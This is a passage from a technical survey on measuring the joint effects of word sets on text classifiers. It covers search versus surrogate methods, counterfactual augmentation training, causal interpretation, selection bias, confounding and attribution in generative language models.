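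They run the model on a prompt and on a changed version, for example with "he" in place of "she". Each component i then gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1. At 0, the component keeps its original output, and at 1 it takes its output from the changed prompt. Values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to increase the effect on the model, while a penalty pushes them toward a small set of ones:

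$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first part favours fewer components. The second is largest when mᵢ is 0.5 and is zero when mᵢ is 0 or 1, so it discourages values in between. The program gradually increases both weights, selects every component whose mᵢ is above 0.5, and stops when the set is small enough.

On GPT2-medium, gradient descent took 1.6 minutes to choose among 384 attention heads, compared with 357 minutes for greedy search. With a tenth of the heads selected, the effect on the bias measure was 0.203 for gradient descent, 0.208 for greedy search, and 0.191 for the heads with the largest individual effects. Gradient descent did worse than this individual ranking on a small Llama 3.2 model, where it reached 0.366 with a tenth of the heads and the ranking reached 0.450. Yan and colleagues note that gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best possible set.

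They didn't apply the method to input words. One could try it by mixing each word's embedding with the mask token's, but the classifier would then process mixtures that never occur in real text. Redundant words would also cause a problem. If a text has three words of praise and all the numbers start at 0, a small change to any one number has almost no effect, so the gradient is almost zero. Starting all three at 0.5 could avoid this.

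### Comparison with beam search

The table compares the methods by what they need and what they return. The beam search figures are for K = 2 and L = 3. The last column gives the largest input sizes used in the experiments described above. These sizes aren't always hard limits.

| Method | What it returns | Runs | Access needed | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | A few sets and their joint effects | At most 194 for 40 candidates, 994 for 200 words | Scores, plus gradients for Song and colleagues' filter | No fixed limit |
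| Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor | A number for every set of up to d words | Grows roughly with the d-th power of length when fitting all sets | Scores | 15 words for d = 4, 63 for d = 2 |
| SPEX | A surrogate for all maskings | About 16,000 to 43,000 | Scores | About 2,000 words |
| ProxySPEX | A surrogate, and the best set to remove according to it | About a tenth of SPEX's for similar accuracy | Scores | About 500 words |
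| Second-order attribution | The influence of each token on every other | Every masking below 20 tokens, a sample above | Network internals | Short prompts |
| MExGen | Scores for single sentences, phrases or words | 5 to 10 per unit at each level for its LIME variant | Text output is enough | News articles |
| Continuous relaxation | One set | Depends on the number of gradient steps | Network internals | Not tested on words |

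Beam search needs far fewer runs than the surrogates because it only looks for one set of words whose removal from this text has a large effect. A surrogate has to predict the scores of many different maskings, most of which look nothing like the original.

A random masking of a 200-word text removes about 100 words, and nearly always between 75 and 125. The joint effect of three words depends on a text with the other 197 in place. SPEX and ProxySPEX could therefore have a high R² on such maskings and still predict that effect badly.

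If a review has ten words of praise, any one of which is enough for a positive prediction, removing all ten changes the label, but a random masking removes all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. A surrogate could leave out this combination and lose almost no accuracy on the other maskings. The influence is also spread over 1,023 Fourier coefficients of equal size, so it isn't sparse. A beam search limited to sets of three words would also miss it.

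So R² is the wrong measure for deciding which method finds the strongest set. A fair test would give each method the same number of runs, have each method find one set of the same fixed size, and compare the real joint effects of those sets. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues included beam search in their removal tests.

For a single short text, an exhaustive search or a wide beam is usually better than a surrogate. A surrogate becomes worthwhile for answering many questions about the same text, or when redundant words may have caused the beam search to miss important sets. Surrogates and beam search also work well together. An experimenter can take the 20 sets with the largest joint effects predicted by a surrogate, add the sets found by beam search, and measure each set directly with one run.

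## Training classifiers on word sets found by search

Song and colleagues built their search to improve classifiers rather than explain them. They alter the word sets it finds in each training text, then train a classifier on both the original and altered texts. They want the classifier to rely on the words that determine the label, so that it makes fewer mistakes on texts from other sources.

### Why half-changed texts are poor training data

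Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of training texts, usually with the opposite label. In early projects, people edited the texts by hand, which is slow and expensive. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2021) automates the editing by replacing influential words with antonyms. Classifiers trained only on the original texts lost 10% to 37% of accuracy on texts that people had edited. Adding the generated copies to the training data raised accuracy by 12% to 25%.

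Changing only "interesting" in "an interesting and important film" leaves a contradictory text that a reader might not consider negative. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes a second problem, which arises even if the new label is right. "Important" now appears in one positive and one negative text, so the classifier learns to ignore it along with "film", which it should ignore.

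They analyze this with a linear model in which some features have a stable relationship with the label and others are spurious. In their simplest case, both kinds are equally strong. Let a be the share of the stable signal that the edits change, and let the error be the mean squared difference from a model that ignores the spurious features. Their definitions give

$$\text{error without augmentation} = \frac{1}{6} \qquad\qquad \text{error with augmentation} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

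Complete edits (a = 1) remove the error. Edits that change half the signal work no better than no augmentation, and smaller edits work worse. The printed proposition gives a break-even point of about 0.77 instead of 0.5, but 0.77 doesn't follow from these definitions. If "interesting" and "important" carried equal signal, changing only one of them would not help.

Joshi and He found the same pattern in RoBERTa models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3% on the negation edits. These are averages over five random seeds.

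### The training method

For each training text, the search returns three word sets. Song and colleagues make one negative example from each set by replacing its words with antonyms or masks, as in the search. They also make one positive example, which should keep the original meaning, by masking each candidate word outside the three sets with probability one half.

The classifier turns all five texts into vectors. A contrastive loss then pulls the original's vector z toward the positive example's vector z⁺ and pushes it away from the negative ones:

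$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \cos(z, z^{+}) + \sum_{l=1}^{3} \alpha_l \cos(z, z_l^{-})\Big)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The weights α sum to one, and a small trainable layer computes them from the three negative vectors. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for the positive example and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 for the negative ones, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.21 = 0.31. (The printed formula has the opposite signs, which would push the original away from the positive example. It works only if cos stands for a distance.)

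The full training loss is the usual classification loss on the original texts plus 0.01 or 0.001 times the contrastive loss. The altered texts have no labels, so a review that is only partly changed harms training less than it would in Wang and Culotta's method, which labels altered texts.

Song and colleagues call the weights a voting mechanism that reduces the influence of badly chosen sets. But the loss also falls when weight moves to the negative example already furthest from the original. That could be the text whose meaning changed most, or just the one the replacements damaged most.

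### Accuracy on other domains

The experiments use twelve datasets in three groups of four: Amazon product reviews, other reviews, and toxic or abusive comments. Song and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on all four in the group. The rival methods included Wang and Culotta's and the one Choi, Jeong and colleagues proposed in *C2L*, which also uses a contrastive loss but alters single words. The table gives the average accuracy over the four test sets.

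| Training data | BERT | BERT, C2L | BERT, word sets | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, C2L | RoBERTa, word sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 77.70 | 77.35 | 80.15 | 79.02 | 81.89 | 82.54 |
| DVDs | 71.89 | 75.91 | 80.84 | 74.89 | 80.41 | 82.41 |
| Electronics | 79.26 | 80.00 | 81.59 | 74.91 | 82.58 | 83.49 |
| Kitchen | 75.71 | 79.82 | 81.72 | 76.99 | 81.75 | 83.90 |
| MR (films) | 82.87 | 84.76 | 86.75 | 86.81 | 89.17 | 89.42 |
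| Foods | 75.20 | 78.09 | 79.95 | 78.14 | 84.62 | 86.60 |
| SST-2 (films) | 86.41 | 86.92 | 88.07 | 87.87 | 89.52 | 91.01 |
| Kindle | 84.91 | 85.15 | 85.53 | 85.22 | 86.24 | 88.40 |
| Davidson (toxic) | 81.91 | 84.32 | 84.70 | 84.24 | 84.75 | 85.68 |
| OffEval (toxic) | 82.38 | 85.04 | 85.11 | 83.96 | 84.94 | 85.74 |
| Abusive (toxic) | 84.62 | 85.03 | 86.46 | 83.58 | 85.47 | 87.19 |
| ToxicTweets (toxic) | 84.56 | 85.59 | 86.21 | 84.52 | 85.17 | 86.39 |

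Training with word sets gave the highest average in every row for both models. The mean gain over ordinary training was 3.3 points for BERT and 4.4 for RoBERTa. The gain over C2L, which better measures what word sets add, was 1.6 points for BERT and 1.4 for RoBERTa.

Each average includes the test set from the training domain. Excluding it raises the gain from 9.0 to 10.5 points for BERT trained on DVD reviews, and from 0.6 to 0.7 for BERT trained on Kindle reviews. But the method lowered the score of BERT trained on ToxicTweets from 87.80 to 86.51 on the Davidson data.

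The results table has no uncertainty intervals, and some entries suggest large random variation. RoBERTa is usually the stronger model, but after ordinary training on electronics reviews it scored 69.54 on book reviews, compared with 83.92 for BERT. If one unlucky training run can lower a score by that much, some of the largest gains may be due to an unusually low baseline score. Without repeated runs, a lead of 0.07 points over C2L, as on OffEval with BERT, is not evidence of an improvement.

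Song and colleagues also saved the version of each model that did best on the training domain's test set, and chose the loss weight and the number of word sets using results on the other domains. Both choices inflate the scores somewhat. The consistency across 24 comparisons (twelve training datasets with two models each) is still fair evidence that the whole method helps, although many of the comparisons share test sets and so aren't independent.

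#### Do the word sets cause the gain?

Song and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the method. One used only the highest-ranked word set, without the weights. The other altered only the most influential single words. Both lowered average accuracy for every training dataset, and the single-word version lowered it more.

The comparison supports altering several words rather than one, but it doesn't show that the search's choice of words matters. Replacing three words makes the negative example less like the original, which may make it a more useful contrast regardless of which words are replaced. The comparison lacks a control that alters the same number of candidate words chosen at random.

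Better accuracy also doesn't prove that the sets contain the true causes of the label. Some clearly contain other words, such as a set for one abusive tweet that consisted of two swear words and "i". Training improved accuracy despite such sets, so the gain doesn't depend on every set being right.

### How often the label flips

Song and colleagues also measured how often an altered text gets a prediction different from the original's true label. With altered versions marked by a bar, their label-flip rate is

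$$\text{LFR} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of texts where the prediction for } \bar{x} \text{ equals the true label of } x}{\text{number of texts}}$$

On the four product-review datasets, whose texts are long, changing the single most influential word had a success rate below 10%. Changing the best word set raised the rate on every dataset, and counting a success if any of three sets worked raised it slightly further.

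This formula counts a text that the classifier already got wrong as a flip. Ordinary BERT trained on DVD reviews gets 76.7% of the DVD test texts right, so the formula would give a flip rate of about 23% on those texts even if no words were changed. Since the reported single-word rates are below 10%, Song and colleagues probably used training texts, where classifiers make few errors. The overcount would then be small, but it's easy to avoid by comparing predictions before and after the change, as *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does.

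Trying three sets also makes success more likely than trying one. If each set independently flipped 20% of texts, at least one would succeed on 49% of them. The real increase was much smaller, probably because the three sets often share most of their words.

Part of the rise in the flip rate from single words to sets comes from how the search works. It ranks single words and larger sets together, so its top set moves the classifier's output at least as far as the best single word does. A higher flip rate shows that larger sets move the classifier further, but it doesn't show that a reader would now call the review negative.

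The label on a training text should match how readers judge it. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label texts that language models had rewritten to change the label. For film reviews, people judged that 42% to 73% of the rewrites had succeeded, depending on the model and method. A BERT classifier trained on such reviews gave success rates 17 to 37 percentage points higher in nine of ten comparisons. (The paper describes the subtraction the other way round, but that would give rates above 100% on another task.) Even the best automatic judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Song and colleagues' antonym swaps are cruder than these rewrites, so their flip rates may also overstate real changes of meaning.

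### Attacks and gender fairness

To test robustness, Song and colleagues used three programs that attack a classifier by altering its most influential words. They limited each attack to one, two or three words and ran it on eight datasets. Classifiers trained with word sets usually lost less accuracy than ordinary BERT or C2L, and their advantage over BERT tended to grow with the number of altered words. Training on texts with several replaced words should help most against attacks that replace several words. The results don't show whether it helps against other kinds of attack, such as paraphrasing.

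The fairness test used comments that contain gendered words:

| Measure | Davidson, BERT | Davidson, word sets | ToxicTweets, BERT | ToxicTweets, word sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions unchanged after swapping gender | 99.10% | 99.51% | 99.04% | 99.22% |
| False-positive gap | 0.0201 | 0.0116 | 0.0228 | 0.0181 |
| False-negative gap | 0.1441 | 0.0949 | 0.0406 | 0.0389 |

The first row shows how often the prediction stays the same when, for example, "she" becomes "he". Each gap is the sum of two differences from the overall error rate, one for comments with male words and one for comments with female words. All six figures improved, and the largest change was in the false-negative gap on Davidson, which fell by a third. But ordinary BERT already kept over 99% of its predictions. The table also doesn't include C2L, so the improvement could come from contrastive training in general.

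### Newer work with language models

Most recent methods use a large language model to write the altered text. This avoids ungrammatical antonym swaps, and the model can change all the necessary words without a search. None of the methods below searches for the combination of words with the largest joint effect.

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the design closest to Song and colleagues'. It also trains on an original, a positive and a negative example, and it chooses words by part of speech. Bae and colleagues delete all the verbs from the data, then all the nouns, and so on, to see which deletions reduce accuracy. They make negative examples by having GPT-4o-mini change a few words of the important kinds, and positive examples by blanking out some words of other kinds.

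With RoBERTa-large, average accuracy over three random seeds and six pairs of training and test domains rose from 89.62 to 91.61. C2L reached only 89.72, a gain of 0.1 points, compared with an average gain of 3.0 points in Song and colleagues' RoBERTa results. The models and datasets differ, but the much smaller gain is another reason to suspect that weak baselines enlarged the gains in the earlier study. Bae and colleagues didn't test Song and colleagues' method.

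One of their examples shows how a language model's rewrite can go wrong. The original review calls a film long, boring and blasphemous, and its writer says they were never so glad to see the ending credits. A human editor reversed the sentiment by changing "boring", "blasphemous" and "glad", a word set with gaps between its members. The language model also changed "long" to "short" and "ending" to "beginning", so the writer now enjoys the beginning credits. A classifier trained on this pair might learn that "ending" is a negative word.

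Other methods choose the words first:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, take the three phrases with the highest attention scores, but mask and rewrite them one at a time.
- Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, give a language model the words with the highest single-word scores and let it edit them together. Redundant words can be missing from such a list.
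- Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, have several classifiers vote on the important words. A language model splits the text into short statements, changes those that contain the chosen words, and writes a new text from the result.

Jin and colleagues use a vote because classifiers differ in which words they rank highest. On long film reviews, all four of their classifiers shared a top-five word in fewer than 10% of cases, though at least two usually did. Song and colleagues' word sets come from one classifier, so they may be less useful for training a different one.

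Two newer contrastive or causal methods still estimate effects word by word. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses necessity and sufficiency to estimate them. *Text Embedding as Treatment*, by Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, extends word-by-word estimates to new or rare words.

The quality of the altered texts affects whether training on them helps. In *Macro* (2026), generated texts from one source improved accuracy on two multilingual datasets, while those from another lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

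In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) check whether a classifier has a shortcut to remove before retraining it. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and writes a small program to detect each one. For patterns that correlate with a label, another model edits the pattern out while trying to preserve the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's output changes. If a text contains several suspected patterns, the model removes them together by default, so the effect attributed to each pattern may be a joint effect.

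In models that compare two sentences, this method confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups of existing texts then raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on a test built to expose such shortcuts. On film-review sentiment, the method found no shortcuts that the classifier used, and retraining on the suspected patterns didn't help. Song and colleagues attribute their gains to fewer shortcuts, but this result makes that explanation less certain for film reviews.

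## What a measured joint effect shows about a language model

Song and colleagues searched for words that change a classifier's output, then trained on them as if they determined the correct label. Whether words change the output, whether they determine the correct label, and how the classifier treats texts in general are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Three claims about the same words

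Suppose that masking "no" and "recommend" in one coffee review lowers a classifier's probability for "negative" from 0.97 to 0.35. Someone could draw any of these conclusions:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The two words changed this classifier's output on this review | Two runs of the classifier, with and without the words |
| The classifier relies on the two words across reviews | The same change in many other reviews, chosen before anyone has seen the effects |
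| The two words make people judge a review negative | Judgments from people who read reviews with and without the words |

The two runs support only the first claim. The classifier might respond quite differently to "I recommend it with no hesitation", and people might still call the masked review negative because it also mentions a sour taste.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which concerns whether two things go together. The next is intervention, which concerns what happens when someone changes one of them. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

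One example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If an experimenter changes some of the model's internal values and it refuses more often, the change caused the extra refusals on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that these values are the mechanism behind refusals in general, or that the change would work against new kinds of attack.

Counterfactuals are usually the hardest claims to check, because nobody can rerun the past. An ordinary classifier is an exception, because we can run it again on an edited review, and that second run is the counterfactual. But each counterfactual concerns a single case, so the result for one review provides no evidence about other reviews.

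Testing a claim across texts is harder for word sets than for single words, because the same set rarely appears in more than one text. If three words each appear in 5% of texts, independently of one another, only about 8 texts in 67,349 would contain all three. An experimenter can create more cases by inserting the words into other texts, though inserting words is a different change from removing them. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If masking "not" raises the score by 0.4 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.4 in the rest, the average effect is zero, so it's best to report the spread too.

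Researchers need experiments on people to learn how wording affects people. Someone who has read one version of a review can't read another as if for the first time, so researchers give different versions to different readers and compare the averages. A classifier's response to "please" can't show whether a company would answer a complaint sooner if the writer had made it polite and kept everything else the same, which is one of the example questions in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020).

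Human judgment is also necessary when a language model generates the explanation. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use a language model to generate hypotheses about how two groups of documents differ, then have people label documents to check whether those differences are real.

### More than one set can be enough

Asking for "the" words behind a decision assumes that there is only one such set. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

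The same thing happens in reviews because people repeat themselves. In "The zip broke and the lining tore", suppose either complaint is enough for a negative label, but the classifier needs both words of a complaint to recognize it. To change the label, an experimenter has to alter at least one word in each complaint. Four pairs work about equally well: "zip" and "lining", "zip" and "tore", "broke" and "lining", and "broke" and "tore". A search will return whichever pair scores slightly higher than the others. If that is "broke" and "lining", the result looks like nonsense, although its measured effect is correct.

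The best remedy is to report all the sets with nearly the same effect and to search for small sets that preserve the label on their own. In this example, the second search returns either "zip" and "broke" or "lining" and "tore", which are the two complaints. Mueller, who writes about parts of a network instead of words, similarly recommends both removing a part where it is normally on and switching it on where it is normally off. For words, switching on means adding "the zip broke" to a neutral review.

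Mueller argues that missing redundant causes is worse than missing causes at random, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses redundant causes would then give a distorted picture. But Mueller notes that causes inside networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet shown complete redundancy among the parts of a large language model.

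Several explanations can also fit the same results even when only one is true, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls underspecification. Suppose a search on the jacket review has tested only removing each of the four words alone and removing "broke" and "tore" together, and only removing the pair changed the label. The label may stay the same as long as one complete complaint remains, or as long as any three of the four words remain. Both rules fit these results, but removing "zip" and "broke" together would distinguish them, because the label should stay the same under the first rule and change under the second.

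### The largest of many effects

When a search picks the largest of thousands of measured effects, that measurement tends to overestimate the true effect. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the largest of many noisy estimates is usually large partly by chance, and that the bias is worst when many candidates are close together.

With a fixed classifier and a fixed mask token, the measurements have no noise, so the largest measured effect on a text is the largest of those tested. This may not hold when the effects are averages over sampled substitutes or sampled answers. The set with the largest effect may also have a smaller effect with another replacement method, in other texts, or after retraining. Part of any large effect may be specific to the original conditions, and searching for the largest effect tends to select sets for which this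 is true.

The bias can be considerable. With 40 candidate words there are 10,700 sets of up to three words. Suppose that none of them has any real effect and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will be about 0.08 on average. (Overlapping sets share some of their errors, which makes the figure somewhat smaller.)

Basu and Chakraborty compare the best of 10,700 sets with 50 random sets of the same size. The best of that many will nearly always beat 50 random ones, even if every difference is noise, so the comparison doesn't show that the best set's larger effect is real. The experimenter should therefore draw new substitutes and measure both the best set and the random sets again. If the best set scored highest only by chance, its new score will be about the same as the others.

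Widening the margin of error is an alternative to taking new measurements. For one set chosen in advance, the 95% interval in this example is the estimate plus or minus 0.04. The simplest correction for choosing among 10,700 sets widens this to plus or minus 0.09. Zrnic and Fithian's method widens the interval less when few candidates come close to the winner, and it remains valid when the estimates' errors are correlated.

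How much correction is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments that pick the better of two treatments. When the treatments differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its effect with another. Using all the data worked best for picking the better treatment. So someone who only wants to find the strongest word set should use every run for the search, while someone who wants to report its effect size should save some for a fresh test.

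For claims across texts, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends finding patterns in one part of a collection and measuring their effects in the other, which imitates a new experiment. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) instead adjusts the statistical test to account for the use of Shapley values to select the features being tested.

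#### Searching an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance.

The paper reports a similar result for a BERT network with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's internal patterns correlated significantly with sentiment. A standard correction would remove these correlations, but the paper warns of harder cases in which an effect is larger than chance would produce but no larger than in a random network.

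An experimenter can apply the same check to word sets by running the whole search on an untrained copy of the classifier, where it will also return a "strongest" set. Because an untrained network's scores may hardly vary, the experimenter can compare how far the top set's effect exceeds those of random sets within each network. If the gap is similar in both, the result reflects the network's design or the replacement method rather than what the classifier learned.

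### Words that change several properties at once

Even a large, repeatable effect shows only that an edit changed the model's output, not which concept was responsible. Removing "could you please" and "thanks" from "Could you please send a replacement, thanks" makes the message less polite, but it also shortens it and turns a question into a command. If a program that sorts complaints now marks the message as urgent, the edit caused the new label, but any of these three changes could be the reason.

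More edits can help show whether the classifier is responding to politeness or grammar, such as a polite statement ("I would be grateful for a replacement") and a rude question ("Are you going to send a replacement or not?"). If the classifier marks only the rude versions as urgent, politeness becomes a better explanation than grammar.

Some properties are hard to separate even in principle. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. The natural effect of optimism includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it, while the isolated effect is that of optimism alone. *Text-Transport* measures the natural effect because optimism without positive emotion is so rare that the isolated effect would be hard to interpret.

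*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead tries to measure the isolated effect, which it defines as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text. This requires a good description of everything else in the text. If the description leaves out something important, the estimate wrongly includes its influence, an error called omitted variable bias.

Gat and colleagues ask a language model to rewrite a text so that one concept changes while the confounders, properties that influence both the concept and the outcome, stay the same. The rewriting shouldn't hold fixed anything that changes *because* the concept changes. In the earlier example, replacing "gripping" with "dull" made "from the first scene" strengthen criticism instead of praise. The replacement caused this change, so it belongs in the total effect. Only someone who wants the direct effect of the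 one word should try to exclude it.

Gat and colleagues also found that averaging over several rewritten or matched texts improved every method they tested, since each text has its own quirks. They proved that counterfactual methods rank the effects of concepts correctly, while methods that use only observed data can get the order wrong because of a hidden confounder. The proof assumes that the altered texts are right on average, which can fail if rewrites make errors such as turning "ending credits" into "beginning credits".

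### Comparing texts that nobody edited

Researchers who study readers often have only existing texts and a record of what happened next. They have to compare texts that contain certain words with texts that don't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. In a study of how positive words affect sales, for example, books might get more positive reviews than films and also sell better. Product category would then be a confounder, so the researchers would have to compare similar products.

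Such a comparison needs overlap, which means every kind of text must have some chance of containing the words and some chance of not containing them. If all the book reviews are positive, there are no negative ones to compare them with. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that common methods can destroy overlap by accident. These methods summarize each text with a neural network or a list of topics, then compare texts with similar summaries. But a good summary of "I loved this book" also records the word "loved". Positive and negative reviews then never have similar summaries, so there is nothing to compare.

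They give a simple limit on how much overlap can remain. Let e be the probability, given a text's summary, that the text contains the words under study, and let R be the lowest possible error rate for guessing this from the summary. For any margin α,

$$\Pr(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

The best possible guess has at least an α chance of being wrong on each text between the two limits, so there can't be many such texts if the average error is small. For example, if the best possible guess is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

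The remedy is to delete or mask the words under study before the computer learns its summaries. In 1,000 simulations with artificial documents, summaries of the full text gave 99.98% of documents a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Masking reduced this to 1.7%. The true effect was 0.5, and a plain comparison of the two groups was off by 0.110 on average. One common way of adjusting for confounders was off by 0.090 with summaries of the full text and by 0.009 with masking.

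Neubrander and colleagues also used about 13,500 real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the correct answer. The table compares masking with one version of an earlier method that learns from the full text. Bias is the average error of the estimates. The last two columns show the median share of texts with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Outcome and confounding | Bias, no adjustment | Bias, full text | Bias, masking | Overlap, full text | Overlap, masking |
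|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, low | 0.151 | 0.169 | 0.029 | 2.2% | 96.0% |
| Yes or no, high | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.100 | 2.2% | 97.7% |
| Numerical, low | 0.606 | 0.142 | −0.043 | 2.9% | 87.0% |
| Numerical, high | 1.060 | 0.163 | −0.067 | 5.5% | 87.9% |

Masking had the smallest bias in every row, but with strong confounding and a yes-or-no outcome, it still left more than 40% of the original error.

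The last test used 8,000 real complaints to a US consumer agency to examine whether hedging words such as "perhaps" affect how often companies respond on time. Without adjustment, hedging seemed to lower the rate of timely responses by 3.3 percentage points. With masking, the estimate was a reduction of 0.6 points, with an interval from 3.5 points lower to 2.3 points higher. The researchers conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval is too wide to rule out a small one. They also built the sample by pairing each late response with a timely one, so half the responses were late and the percentages don't apply to complaints in general.

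An experimenter can avoid most confounding by editing each text and comparing the classifier's scores for the two versions, because both versions of a review have the same product category. Comparing scores for different texts instead reintroduces confounding. Even with edits, the average effect describes only the texts tested.

### Language models as classifiers

Many people now classify text by asking a general-purpose language model instead of training a separate classifier. The model's answer also depends on the wording of the instructions, so a joint effect measured with one prompt describes the model and that prompt together. The simplest way to check whether the effect holds under other wordings is to repeat the measurement with several reasonable prompts.

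The measured joint effect also depends on whether a label word's probability is taken alone or relative to the other label's. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.02, and most of the rest goes to other answers, such as "favourable". Removing two words from the review lowers the two label probabilities to 0.30 and 0.01. The probability of "positive" has fallen by 0.30, but "positive" is still thirty times as likely as "negative". Dividing the probability of "positive" by the sum for both labels gives 0.97 before and after the removal, so the joint effect on the choice between them is zero.

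Some companies' interfaces return only a sampled answer, without probabilities. An experimenter can estimate the probabilities by running the model many times on each version of the text. If the model answers "positive" in 90 of 100 runs with the original text and in 60 of 100 without the word set, the estimated joint effect is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.06. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 3,300 runs of each version, so searching thousands of sets is rarely practical. Closed interfaces let experimenters edit the text but not use attention masks or gradients. Experimenters should record the model version, because a company can replace the model behind its interface.

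#### Text that is both output and input

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score therefore has no clear meaning until the researcher states five things: the score being explained, what stays fixed, which output is in question, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive credit.

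Nguyen tested this with integrated gradients on 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of it and the question received 25%. The question may have mattered more than its 25% share, since the model wrote those tokens in response to it. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

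The choice of score mattered too. Rankings based on the same token's logit, log-probability and probability had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. Part of this disagreement is specific to integrated gradients. When joint effects are measured by replacing words, probability and log-probability always rank the sets in the same order, because log-probability increases with probability. The logit can still give a different order because it doesn't depend on the scores of competing tokens.

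The choice of what to hold fixed matters most when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose a model reads a film review and writes, "The reviewer calls the acting superb, so the label is positive." If the experimenter removes "superb" from the review but keeps the written reasoning, the answer will probably stay the same, because the reasoning repeats the word. If the model writes new reasoning from the edited review, the answer may change. Keeping the old reasoning measures the word's direct effect on the answer, while letting the model write new reasoning measures its total effect. The total effect shows whether the review would have received another label without the word.

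The effects of the separate steps don't reliably show the total effect. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. Similarly, removing a word might change the model's reasoning, and changing the reasoning might change the label, yet removing the word might have no effect on the label.

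### Keeping the randomness fixed

When a model samples its answers, two runs can differ by chance alone. A true counterfactual asks what the model would have written with the same luck. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, make this question exact by separating the luck from the rest of the calculation. For each position t, they add a random number u to the logit ℓ of every possible token w and choose the token with the highest total:

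$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big]$$

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this procedure chooses each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. To generate a counterfactual text, Ravfogel and colleagues keep all the random numbers and change only the model or the earlier words. Nobody knows the random numbers for a text that already exists, so the researchers draw a set at random from those that would have produced it.

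Suppose a model gives "positive" a logit of 2 and "negative" a logit of 0, so it answers "positive" 88% of the time. Removing two words from the review lowers the "positive" logit to 0.5 and the share of positive answers to 62%. In one run, the random numbers added to the logits were 0.3 for "positive" and 1.1 for "negative". The totals were 2.3 and 1.1, so the model answered "positive". With the same random numbers but the two words removed, the totals would have been 0.8 and 1.1, and the model would have answered "negative".

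With the randomness fixed, removing the words would have changed 29% of the runs that answered "positive". Sampling new answers after removing the words would give "negative" 38% of the time, compared with 12% when nothing is removed. Both methods give an average effect of 26 percentage points, so fixed randomness is only necessary for claims about a particular answer.

Such claims also assume a particular way of adding randomness. No experiment can check this assumption, because other ways could produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has a long history in research on how people make choices.

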